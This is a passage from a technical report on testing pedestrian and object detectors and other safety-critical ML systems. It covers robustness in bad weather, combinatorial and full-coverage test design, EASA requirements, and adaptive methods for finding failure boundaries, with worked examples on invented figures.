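The criterion works just as well with detection probabilities, and using them avoids the problem with averaged scores. For example, the invented pedestrian detector in the report's first table has a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a required detection probability of 0.90. At 30 mph on a dry road, it must reach that probability at 25.8 metres.

With 75 metres of visibility it does, since its detection probability is still 0.95 at 30 metres. With 50 metres of visibility, the probability falls from 0.95 at 20 metres to 0.86 at 30 metres. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives just under 0.90 at 25.8 metres, so the boundary for this speed and road is at a visibility of slightly more than 50 metres. The straight line is an assumption, so a tester would want more images at about 26 metres.

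A wet road has less friction, so the detector must meet the requirement at 50.7 metres instead. The same detector now fails in fog with 75 metres of visibility, because the probability is already down to 0.88 at 40 metres. The result for clear air is still undecided, because the table stops at 40 metres.

### Detectors trained on clear days

Tests in simulated weather don't establish how well detectors work in real weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day street images from the BDD100K dataset. They then tested the detectors on clear images from BDD100K and on 3,134 images from the ACDC dataset, taken in fog, rain or snow or at night. The table gives mean average precision for cars, buses, trucks and people in clear conditions, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the percentage by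 which it fell in each of the other conditions.

| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the hardest condition for every detector, but the size of the drop in score depends on very few vehicles, because the score weights all four classes equally and the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For YOLO11m, precision fell by 78% for buses and 91% for trucks, compared with 22% for cars and 35% for people. DETR's ranking is also doubtful, because it scored so low even on clear days that its training had probably gone badly.

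The most surprising result is that fog made hardly any difference to the overall scores, although precision for people fell by 9 to 13%. An earlier study, *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues, 2021), found that artificial fog cut YOLOv3's score from 77.5% to 34.2%. One likely reason for the difference is that ACDC labels images as fog without giving the visibility in metres, so the images may show mostly thin fog or nearby objects. The fog images also come from different streets than the clear ones, and several detectors scored slightly higher on them. Without visibility measurements, this table can't establish that a car can drive in fog.

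Mahin and colleagues also checked whether confidence scores matched the share of correct boxes. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed below 3 percentage points in all conditions. But YOLO11m found 55% of people on clear days and only 36% at night. A runtime monitor that tracked only the confidence of reported boxes could miss this drop.

### Camera settings that cause the most harm

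All these tests fix the conditions in advance. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead search for the camera settings that most degrade the model's performance. Bird's-eye-view models combine images from several cameras around a car and place the objects they find on a map seen from above. The framework alters each camera's image by shifting its colours, by scaling and shifting it, or by adding motion blur. It needs only the model's outputs.

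To guide the search, the researchers add up the distances between each true object and the nearest predicted one of the same class, capping each distance so that a completely lost object counts only once. The search divides the range of settings into smaller and smaller regions and concentrates on those where this total is high or rising quickly. They tested ten models on a small part of nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, with up to 2,500 queries per search. Colour could change by up to 30% and size or position by up to 10%, and the blur was 9 pixels wide. The table gives mean average precision for four of the models.

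| Model | Original images | Colour shift | Scaling and shifting | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer (ResNet-101) | 36.7% | 28.2% | 14.9% | 22.9% |
| ORA3D | 35.9% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| PETR (VoVNet, 1600) | 38.0% | 18.4% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| BEVDet | 30.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PETR had the best score of the four models on the original images, but colour shift and blur lowered its score far more than PolarFormer's. BEVDet had performed well in earlier tests with random corruptions, which made it seem more robust than it was.

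The team then compared searched settings with random ones on all 6,019 validation frames, using a small version of the model BEVFormer. To save time, they searched on only one frame in twenty and reused the settings for the frames that followed. The best of five random settings lowered precision from 13.2% to between 11.2% and 12.2%, depending on the type of change, while the searched settings lowered it to below 1%. A version that also uses earlier frames was much more resistant: its precision fell from 37.0% to between 18.1% and 26.7%.

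A result like this shows that a harmful setting exists within the allowed range, but not how likely a real camera is to have it. The search can alter every camera in a different way at once, which a single loose mounting or dirty lens would not do. The result is more useful for setting tolerances. A tester could narrow the permitted scaling and shifting from 10% until the search stops finding serious losses, then check that the cameras on real cars stay within that range.

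## Covering combinations of conditions

Most of the tests so far vary one or two conditions at a time, but a car on the road encounters many at once, such as a crouching child behind a parked car at dusk in the rain. The factor table for the pedestrian detector allows 6 × 8 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 184,320 combinations of levels. The constraint on the two occlusion factors removes the impossible ones and leaves 119,808, which would require about 12 million images at a hundred per combination. Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, uses far fewer tests but still includes every combination of levels within any small group of factors.

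### Measures of coverage

The most demanding measure is full-product coverage, the share of valid cells that contain at least one test:

full-product coverage = (valid cells with a test) / (all valid cells)

t-way coverage looks at only t factors at a time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it for a dataset D as

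CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of levels of any t factors, and Dₜ is the set of those that occur somewhere in D. With t = 2, the measure counts pairs of levels, such as "dusk" with "lying". If t equals the number of factors, it is the same as full-product coverage. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests with a t-way coverage of 100%.

Both measures compare a dataset with everything the table allows. Set-difference coverage compares two datasets with each other, usually test data T and training data S:

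SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the combinations that occur in T but not in S. If the test images contain 400 different pairs of levels and 60 of these never occur in the training images, the set-difference coverage is 15%. Despite the name "coverage", a high value means that the training data lack a large share of the combinations in the test data.

### Building a set that covers every pair

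The eight factors in the table form 28 pairs. Multiplying the numbers of levels in each pair and adding the products gives 623 pairs of levels. The occlusion constraint makes seven of these impossible, which leaves 616.

Each test fixes one level of every factor, so it covers one pair of levels for each of the 28 pairs of factors. For example, a test with a walking pedestrian at 30 metres in thin fog at dusk covers "30 metres" with "dusk" and "walking" with "dusk", among other pairs. A covering array for pairs needs at least 48 tests, because distance and heading alone have 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of levels and each test can contain only one of them. Covering triples takes at least 240 tests, because distance, heading and occluded fraction have 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 combinations.

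Software usually builds such a set greedily, choosing each new test to cover as many uncovered pairs as possible. The table shows this for three factors with two levels each, which give 12 pairs of levels.

| Test | Light | Fog | Rain | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | None | 3 |
| 2 | Night | Dense | Heavy | 3 |
| 3 | Day | Dense | None | 2 |
| 4 | Night | Clear | None | 2 |
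| 5 | Day | Clear | Heavy | 2 |

Greedy choices don't always give the smallest set. If the second test had been a day with dense fog and heavy rain, it would also have covered three new pairs, and two more tests would have completed the set, for a total of four. A generator can try different ways of breaking ties and keep the smallest set. In the pedestrian example, illumination and rain have only 12 pairs of levels, so every test after the twelfth repeats at least one pair, and coverage grows more slowly.

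Testers rarely need to write their own generator. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several existing tools, including ACTS, AETG, PICT and CASA.

Covering every pair leaves most of the space untested. If 48 tests covered all 616 pairs, they would cover only 0.04% of the cells. Each test contains 56 triples, so the 48 tests would cover at most 2,688 of the 5,559 valid triples, or 48%.

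### Pairwise coverage of driving data

In 2020, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch applied the technique to camera data for automated driving. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, they modelled a child crossing in front of a car at a junction. Their ten factors included time of day, haze, street condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. These gave 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after they added the constraint that a wet or icy street always shows reflections. The generator PICT produced the following test sets.

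| Factors combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |
| 10 (all) | 9,216 | 9,216 |

The test set for pairs is close to the smallest possible, because the two factors with the most levels have five and four, and covering every pairing of those levels takes at least 20 tests. Covering pairs or triples takes few tests, but each further factor included in the combinations multiplies the number of tests by two or three.

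The team already had eight simulated scenarios of this scene, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. Starting from these, PICT added 15 tests to cover the rest. The total of 23 is only two more than the 21 needed from scratch, so a developer can reuse earlier scenarios with little redundancy.

Gladisch and colleagues also drew tests at random to imitate unplanned data collection. Random sets of 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually covered every pair. Random testing therefore covers about nine tenths of the pairs with the same number of tests as the systematic approach, but needs nearly five times as many to cover all of them reliably. The missed pairs could matter a great deal if they include the dangerous ones. However, the study only counted combinations and did not run a detector on the tests, so its results can't show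 whether the systematic sets reveal more failures.

Finally, they measured two public collections of street images. Neither recorded the weather or light in enough detail, so they used the objects in view as factors, noting whether each of 34 or 38 classes was present. In Cityscapes, the 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. The 10,557 images in Audi's A2D2 collection covered 96.4%. Some of the gaps are harmless. Many of the missing pairs in Cityscapes, for instance, involved labels that had the same value in every image, such as the label for the camera's own car. Other gaps are informative. The validation images contained no tunnels, so they can't be used to test how a model performs in one. These percentages describe only which objects appear together, so a collection could score well even if it had no foggy images.

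### Gaps between training and test data

If a detector does worse on combinations missing from its training data, set-difference coverage could help testers find weak spots before running any tests. Cody and colleagues examined this with a handwritten-digit classifier, which they trained on upright digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, how dark the image was, and its "region". To find the region, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers, and divided a two-dimensional map of those numbers into 25 squares.

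They then separated rotated images whose pairs of levels had all occurred in the training data from images with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, no new pairs | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% |

Images with new pairs were harder to classify at every angle, so the measure identified difficult cases. But it did little to predict the overall collapse in accuracy. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images contained no new pair, and the classifier still got 79% of those wrong. Rotation was not one of the four factors, and of those four, only region was sensitive to it.

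Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error without the region factor. This factor directly measures how unusual an image looks, because a new pair of digit and region means, for example, that a rotated 7 landed on a part of the map where no upright 7 had been. A table of distances, fog and postures has no equivalent factor. The result also depended on the direction of the comparison. The share of training pairs missing from the test images rose steadily from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. The share of test pairs missing from the training images, which a tester looking for untrained conditions would naturally calculate, stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend.

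A follow-up, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), found that the measure's usefulness varies between datasets. It compared the coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified items in six tables of data, on subjects such as wine and breast cancer. Transforming the data so that different classes lay further apart increased the difference in coverage between the two groups in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it about the same in five and reduced it in three. Part of the difference may come from group size, because an accurate classifier makes few errors and a small group contains fewer of the training pairs. None of this work involved a detector or real road images, so it supports looking closely at untrained combinations but doesn't justify trusting the trained ones.

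### From coverage to a safety claim

If a detector passes every test in a set that covers every pair of levels, it has no failures anywhere in the ODD, provided that the factor table is complete, the detector behaves the same way throughout each level, every failure depends on at most two factors, and one image is enough to reveal a failure. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a learned detector.

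#### Complete factors

A test set can reach 100% coverage without varying clothing if the table of factors omits it. Adding a factor later requires few extra tests. Gladisch and colleagues built a model of roads and lanes with 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, for which PICT needed 420 tests to cover all pairs. They then added road friction, with four levels. This quadrupled the number of combinations, but a new set still needed only 420 tests because the tests could vary friction along with the other factors.

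The developer would need 63 more tests if all the old ones had used normal friction, but typically none if friction had varied at random. Varying and recording unlisted conditions from the start therefore means that adding a missing factor later takes few or no extra tests, although someone still has to notice that the factor is missing.

#### Uniform levels

Coverage treats all values within a level as equivalent, so it can hide narrow failures. Testers also can't assume that the strongest level is the hardest. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by altering the image and the wording of the question at the same time, each at four strengths. For two models from the Qwen family, a substantial number of questions survived each change alone and every pair of changes at full strength. Between 11% and 14% of these questions still failed at some combination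 of lower strengths. The researchers generated each strength separately, so a weaker change might, for example, alter a different letter in the question than a stronger one.

Testers can split a level where misses cluster, but how many tests this adds depends on the factor. Splitting each of the three rain levels in two leaves the minimum at 48 tests, since 6 × 8 is still 48. Splitting each of the six distances in two doubles the minimum to 96.

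#### Failures that need only a few factors

The argument for testing pairs of conditions comes from ordinary software. Most software faults depend on the interaction of two to four components, according to research that Cody and Freeman cite. For example, a program might crash only when a customer has a discount and pays in a foreign currency, because one line of code handles that case wrongly, and any test with both conditions would expose the fault.

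A detector has no such line of code, and small losses can accumulate. Suppose it finds everyone in ideal conditions, and each of six mildly difficult conditions multiplies its detection probability by 0.98. Any two together reduce it to 96%, any five to just over 90%, and all six to 88.6%. The detector therefore fails a 90% requirement only when all six are present, even though no condition makes the effect of another worse. A test set could cover every combination of five conditions and still never include all six together.

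The best evidence for low-order testing is that it may let testers predict such losses. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured accuracy under one or two image changes at a time and trained a simple statistical model to predict accuracy under three or four. With three kinds of change and six levels each, including "none", there are 216 combinations. They ran the 91 that involve at most two changes and predicted the other 125. They tried this on four image tasks and one language task. For accuracy averaged over groups of combinations, they report an error of less than 7%. The largest error for the group with three strong changes was 10.9 percentage points.

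One task ran the YOLOv11 detector on 1,000 driving images with changes in position, scale, contrast and brightness. It was easier to predict than some tasks with ten times as many images, possibly because some of the changes had little effect. Predictions with errors of this size can help a tester choose where to test, but they can't replace a test close to the boundary, because a cell with a predicted detection probability of 0.92 could actually be at 0.82.

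Arif and colleagues also describe a check for interaction. If two conditions act independently, the accuracy under both should be the product of the accuracies under each. Suppose a detector finds everyone in clear, dry air, 90% of people in fog and 80% in rain. The expected rate in fog and rain together is 72%. If it finds only 65% of people in 1,000 images with both, the shortfall is

(0.72 − 0.65) / √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1000) ≈ 4.9

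standard errors, far too large to be chance. The tester should then run tests with three or more factors that include this pair. Their own method can go wrong when three conditions interact in a way that no pair reveals, but adding a modest number of three-way tests improved its predictions.

Wan and Wang provide the main evidence on the other side. For each of the two Qwen models, they took the questions that the model answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes, then tested them under 400 combinations of an image change and a text change. The models failed on between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests. About 90% of the failures recurred when rerun, so random variation explains few of them. The table shows the share of questions with at least one failure that different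 choices of 25 combined tests would have found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from failures of other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice, but testing the strongest changes first did better than both. The order learned from other models did best, though it requires complete results from those models. For a detector, results from earlier versions could be used instead.

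These failures also show that the number of factors in a failure depends partly on how the tester describes the conditions. Wan and Wang built their arrays from four factors, the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. A failure that needs slight blur and moderately garbled letters involves all four, so a pairwise array can miss it. If the tester instead combines kind and strength into single levels such as "slight blur", with one image factor and one text factor of 20 levels each, the same failure involves only two factors, but covering all pairs requires all 400 tests.

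The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Arif and colleagues predicted averages over many images, while Wan and Wang followed individual questions. A detection probability is an average, so Arif and colleagues' result is closer to what a tester of pedestrian detection needs. Wan and Wang's result comes from a different task, in which half of each change was to text, but it is still a strong reason not to assume that a pedestrian detected in every pairwise test will be detected in all conditions. For detectors, there is still too little evidence to say that combining two, three or any other number of factors is enough. The stop-sign simulations, in which the ambulance alone caused most of the delay, fit the premise, but that comparison covered only a few scenes.

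#### One image per combination

Software normally gives the same result for the same input, but a detector's results vary between images of the same cell, so a single image can easily miss a problem. A problem with a particular pair of levels is more likely to show up if the pair is tested more than once. In a balanced set of 48 tests, each pair of rain and illumination levels appears four times, but each pair of distance and heading levels appears only once. If the detection probability is 0.6 for a particular pair of rain and illumination levels, the detector still has a 13% chance of passing all four tests.

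The obvious remedy is to use more images per test. With 100 images for each of the 48 tests, the tester needs 4,800 images and gets about 1,600 for each rain level and 400 for each pair of rain and illumination levels. This measures the average effect of each factor very efficiently, which is probably the strongest practical argument for covering arrays. The tester still has to infer the detection probability in the other 119,760 cells, and even in the tested cells, having only 100 images limits what a developer can claim about failure rates.

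### EASA's demand for complete coverage

Full-product coverage tests every combination of conditions, so testers don't have to assume that failures involve only a few factors. Aviation regulators are moving in this direction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper that guides developers seeking approval for machine learning systems. The paper's second issue, from March 2024, calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness.

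This requirement is part of objective DM-08, which EASA classes as "verification of verification". It applies again whenever a developer reuses an approved model, even if the only change is the hardware that runs it. For many other objectives, the developer can rely on evidence from the earlier project.

EASA is still developing its guidance into regulation. It published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA announced the third issue with a ten-week consultation. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposed specifications closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September. A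 second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The concept paper does not define the necessary level of completeness. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose the strictest reading, in which the test data must reach every relevant combination. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, make this manageable by shrinking the space before they measure coverage. Developers first group related parameters, for instance by merging the type and intensity of precipitation into one. They then work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependency follows from physics or only from a pattern in the data. Next they write constraints that exclude impossible or harmless combinations. They divide each remaining parameter into ranges, called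 bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more for safety. Finally, a program checks which combinations of bins the existing data reach:

r = (relevant combinations with at least one data point) / (all relevant combinations)

Coverage is complete only if r = 1. Otherwise, the program lists the uncovered combinations, and the developers turn these into new tests and repeat the check.

### The collision-avoidance case

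Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a camera-free system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations.

The researchers first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. They then applied two constraints. One excludes aircraft too far apart in altitude to come into conflict in the time left. With t seconds to go and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest relevant difference in feet is

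h(t) = min(1500, 100 + 3200·t/60)

At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds on the full range of 1,500 feet is relevant. The other constraint excludes aircraft that are already moving apart. Together, the two constraints cut the number of combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

The existing data contained 1.97 million recorded states but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. This is unsurprising, since the recordings came from earlier projects that had not aimed for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The list of 74,415 combinations that still need a test is more useful than the coverage figure.

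Stefani and colleagues say their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude constraint, which follows from the aircraft's maximum vertical speed. The other steps are more debatable. By far the largest reduction came from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice, so the result doesn't cover encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart also leaves untested whether the system wrongly tells one of them to turn back towards the other. The researchers call coverage necessary but not sufficient, since a data point in a bin shows only that someone tested that region, not that the system behaved correctly there.

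### Applying the method to images

For the pedestrian detector, constraints would probably remove less. The closest equivalent of the altitude rule is a rule based on stopping distance. At 30 mph, a car needs 25.8 metres to stop on a dry road, so a developer could exclude pedestrians at 40 metres or more when it isn't raining. On a wet road the car needs 50.7 metres, so all six distances would still need testing. If roads were wet only when it rained, this rule would cut the number of cells by 17%, from 119,808 to 99,840. For a faster car, the developer would need to test the longer distances on dry roads too.

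Grouping factors could eliminate more cells but is riskier. Merging fog and rain into one visibility factor with four levels would reduce the original number of cells by two thirds, to 39,936. But fog and rain affect detectors differently, so the merged factor could hide the failures the tester wants to find. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking for this by temporarily splitting the group again.

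In its current form, the method requires parameters that are continuous or have a natural order, such as light in lux or visibility in metres. Posture and occluded region have no such order, so testers would have to treat each posture and each region separately. Measuring coverage is also harder, because someone has to label each street image with its fog, occluded fraction and posture before a program can assign it to a cell.

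The largest difference from the aircraft case is how much inputs can vary within a cell. An aircraft cell spans about 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time, so two data points in it are nearly the same input. Two images of a crouching pedestrian at 30 metres in the rain can differ in almost every pixel. A single image would be enough to count that cell as covered, but it would be little evidence of how often the detector finds people in those conditions. Testers who want both complete coverage and many images per cell would have to generate most of the images by computer, and those images are useful only if a detector's results on them predict its results on real ones.

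## Searching for the boundary with adaptive tests

A fixed test plan, such as a covering array, uses as many tests on easy conditions as on ones where the model might fail. Adaptive methods use earlier results to choose the next test. They serve three aims that people often confuse: finding one failure (falsification), finding many different failures, and locating the border of the failure region.

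### Three aims on one map

The table gives invented detection probabilities for the pedestrian detector when only distance and occluded fraction vary.

| Distance | 0% occluded | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 20 m | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 30 m | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 40 m | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
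| 50 m | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 60 m | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the requirement is 0.90, 18 of the 30 cells fail. Seventeen of them form one large region, and the other, at 10 metres with 20% occlusion, is isolated. The border runs between neighbouring cells where one passes and the other fails. There are 12 such pairs, including three around the isolated cell.

Suppose a simple falsifier starts at 30 metres with 40% occlusion, measures the neighbouring cells, moves to the one with the lowest detection probability and repeats. Its first move takes it to a failing cell, and it continues to 60 metres and 80% occlusion, where the detector finds almost nobody. By then it has measured 14 cells but only three of the 12 border pairs, and it has missed the isolated failure. Measuring the 11 cells along the main border would have revealed nine pairs. A search designed to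 find many different failures could reach both failing regions without showing where either one ends.

A single failure is also weak evidence that a learned detector falls short of its requirement. A detector with a detection probability of 0.97 in a cell still misses three pedestrians in a hundred there, so a falsifier that stops at the first miss may report a failure in a cell that meets the requirement.

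### Random and evolutionary search

Random search is the baseline. If failing conditions make up a share q of the space, and one test is enough to expose a failure there, the chance that n random tests find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Random search takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a region that fills 1% of the space. The region's shape and location don't affect this chance, so an isolated pocket is as easy to find as an equally large part of the main region.

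Evolutionary search starts with a population of random tests and scores each by how badly the model does. It keeps the tests with the worst results and makes new ones from them. Mutation changes a level, for example from dusk to night, and crossover combines two tests, for example by taking the pose from one and the weather from the other. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) points out that this kind of search is meant for optimisation, whereas exploratory testing is meant for discovery. On the map above, optimising would concentrate the tests in the bottom right-hand corner.

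Adding a second criterion can spread the tests out. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches combinations of input changes at different severities for those that greatly reduce performance while altering the input only a little. A mild change that still causes a failure is also more informative about the border than a severe one. The search keeps each combination that no other beats on both criteria, and favours those with few similar neighbours. In one comparison, it scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly a search finds all the best combinations, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a search that always moved to the highest-scoring neighbour.

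### Learned adversaries

Evolutionary search returns a list of failures. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018), in *SADA*, instead trained a network to generate settings that make a model fail. They tested the detector YOLOv3 on objects from 12 classes rendered in a simulated street, and varied eight parameters, including camera position and light direction. A scene counted as a failure if the detector's confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or lower.

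For each class, they rendered 20,000 random scenes and kept the settings of the worst 100. They then trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of competing networks. The generator turns random numbers into scene settings, and the discriminator is trained to tell these settings from the worst 100. As training continues, the two sets become harder to distinguish. In a step called boosting, they added the generated settings to the original pool, selected the worst again and retrained the networks.

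The table shows how often the settings from each method caused a failure. The last column comes from a similar experiment on a driving model that had to complete one turn in a simulator.

| Method | YOLOv3, 8 parameters | Driving model, 3 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 45.7% | 18% |
| Gaussian-process regression | 45.3% | 100% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1% | Not run |
| Learned adversary | 74.5% | 98% |
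| Learned adversary with boosting | 80.5% | 100% |

A simple regression model did as well as the learned adversary with three parameters, but no better than chance with eight. In the generated settings, views from above the front or rear of an object often fooled YOLOv3, while the object's colour mattered little.

A generator can suffer from mode collapse, in which it produces nearly the same setting every time. Hamdi and colleagues checked that the generated settings varied and differed from their nearest training examples, but this does not show that the settings cover every kind of failure. The detector failed on nearly half the random scenes, so the worst 100 were little more than 1% of the failures. A generator trained on those 100 learns about the middle of the failure region and very little about its edge.

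### Adaptive stress testing

The worst failures may be very unlikely on the road, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied it to a lidar system that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. They used a physical model of rain to remove, shift or add laser points in 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes.

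At each moment in a scene, the search chooses a disturbance a and receives a reward:

- log P(a), where P(a) is the probability of that disturbance, if the scene continues
- 0 if the system fails
- a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely one that leads to a failure. The researchers searched the sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many branches and explores the promising ones more.

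In a simpler example, each laser point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, so removing one more point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search found that removing 15 points at a single moment turned the vehicle's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, and the system then predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. An attack designed to hide the vehicle removed 112 points.

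In the full experiment, the system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres or badly mispredicted its path. In heavy rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, the tree search found failures in 51.2% of scenes, while random search with the same number of iterations found them in 25.1%. In rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The tree search took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so the tree search's advantage per hour of computing was smaller, especially in lighter rain.

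A likely failure is a good candidate for the next round of development. But the method stops at one failure per scene, and the likelihood it assigns to a failure depends on the rain model. The method also doesn't estimate the rainfall at which the system becomes unreliable.

### Pairs on either side of the border

A boundary pair consists of two nearly identical tests, one that the model passes and one that it fails. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) searched for such pairs to test a model that steers a simulated car along a lane. They kept the track and weather fixed and varied the car's starting position, direction and speed.

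The search starts from a state that the model handles well and changes it repeatedly to build a sequence of states, without running the simulator after each change. It then simulates the last state. If the model fails there, the search tests the middle state and keeps halving the part of the sequence that contains the change from pass to fail. A sequence of 16 states needs about four more tests.

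The researchers also asked whether an expert driver could recover from the failing state. If one could not, the failure may be due to physics rather than the model. They retrained models on expert driving from recoverable states, and the success rate on separate tracks as much as tripled.

The same halving works for distance. If a detector passes at 20 metres and fails at 60, testing at 40, then at 30 or 50, and so on narrows the gap from 40 metres to 1.25 in five steps. But each step needs a batch of images. In the map's cell at 40 metres with 40% occlusion, the detector finds 78% of pedestrians, so a single image would probably show a detection. The search would then move farther away and never return to the nearer half, where the border lies. Halving also finds only one crossing, even if there are several between the two starting points.

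### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation tries to map the whole boundary by finding all conditions in which an unknown function exceeds a threshold. For a detector, these conditions form the acceptable set, where p(x) ≥ r.

It begins with a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. The strength of the link between two conditions a distance d apart is

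k(d) = s² · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where s is how far detection probabilities typically stray from their average, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the link fades. After some tests, the surrogate gives each untested condition an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ:

μ(x) = m + **k**ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹(**y** − m)

σ²(x) = s² − **k**ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹**k**

Here m is the average assumed before testing, **y** holds the measured detection rates, and v is the variance of the measurement noise. K holds the links between tested conditions, **k** holds the links between x and each tested condition, and I is the identity matrix. Near a tested condition, the estimate stays close to the measurement and the uncertainty is small.

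An acquisition rule then selects the next test. The rule known as straddle favours conditions that are both uncertain and close to the threshold:

a(x) = 1.96·σ(x) − |μ(x) − r|

Suppose a tester wants to find the distance limit at 40% occlusion and has measured detection rates of 0.97 at 10 metres and 0.33 at 60 metres. The required detection rate is 0.90. The surrogate uses m = 0.65, s = 0.2, ℓ = 20 metres and v = 0.001, where v is roughly the noise variance from 100 images.

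| Candidate | Estimate | Standard deviation | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 30 m | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 40 m | 0.56 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 50 m | 0.41 | 0.10 | −0.31 |

The next test is at 20 metres. A falsifier would have chosen 50 metres, where the estimate is lowest, and a rule based on uncertainty alone would have chosen 30 or 40.

The test at 20 metres gives 0.95. The surrogate updates all its estimates, and 30 metres now has the highest score. Testing there gives 0.91. The estimate at 30 metres becomes 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and this distance still has the highest score, so the tester should take more images there before trying other distances. The surrogate already predicts with high confidence that the perception model fails at 40 and 50 metres.

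Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, use a cautious rule to decide which conditions are safe. In terms of detection probability, it accepts a condition only if

μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≥ r

with β = 1.64 for 95% confidence. After the three steps above, 20 metres qualifies (0.965 − 1.64 × 0.025 = 0.92), but 30 metres does not.

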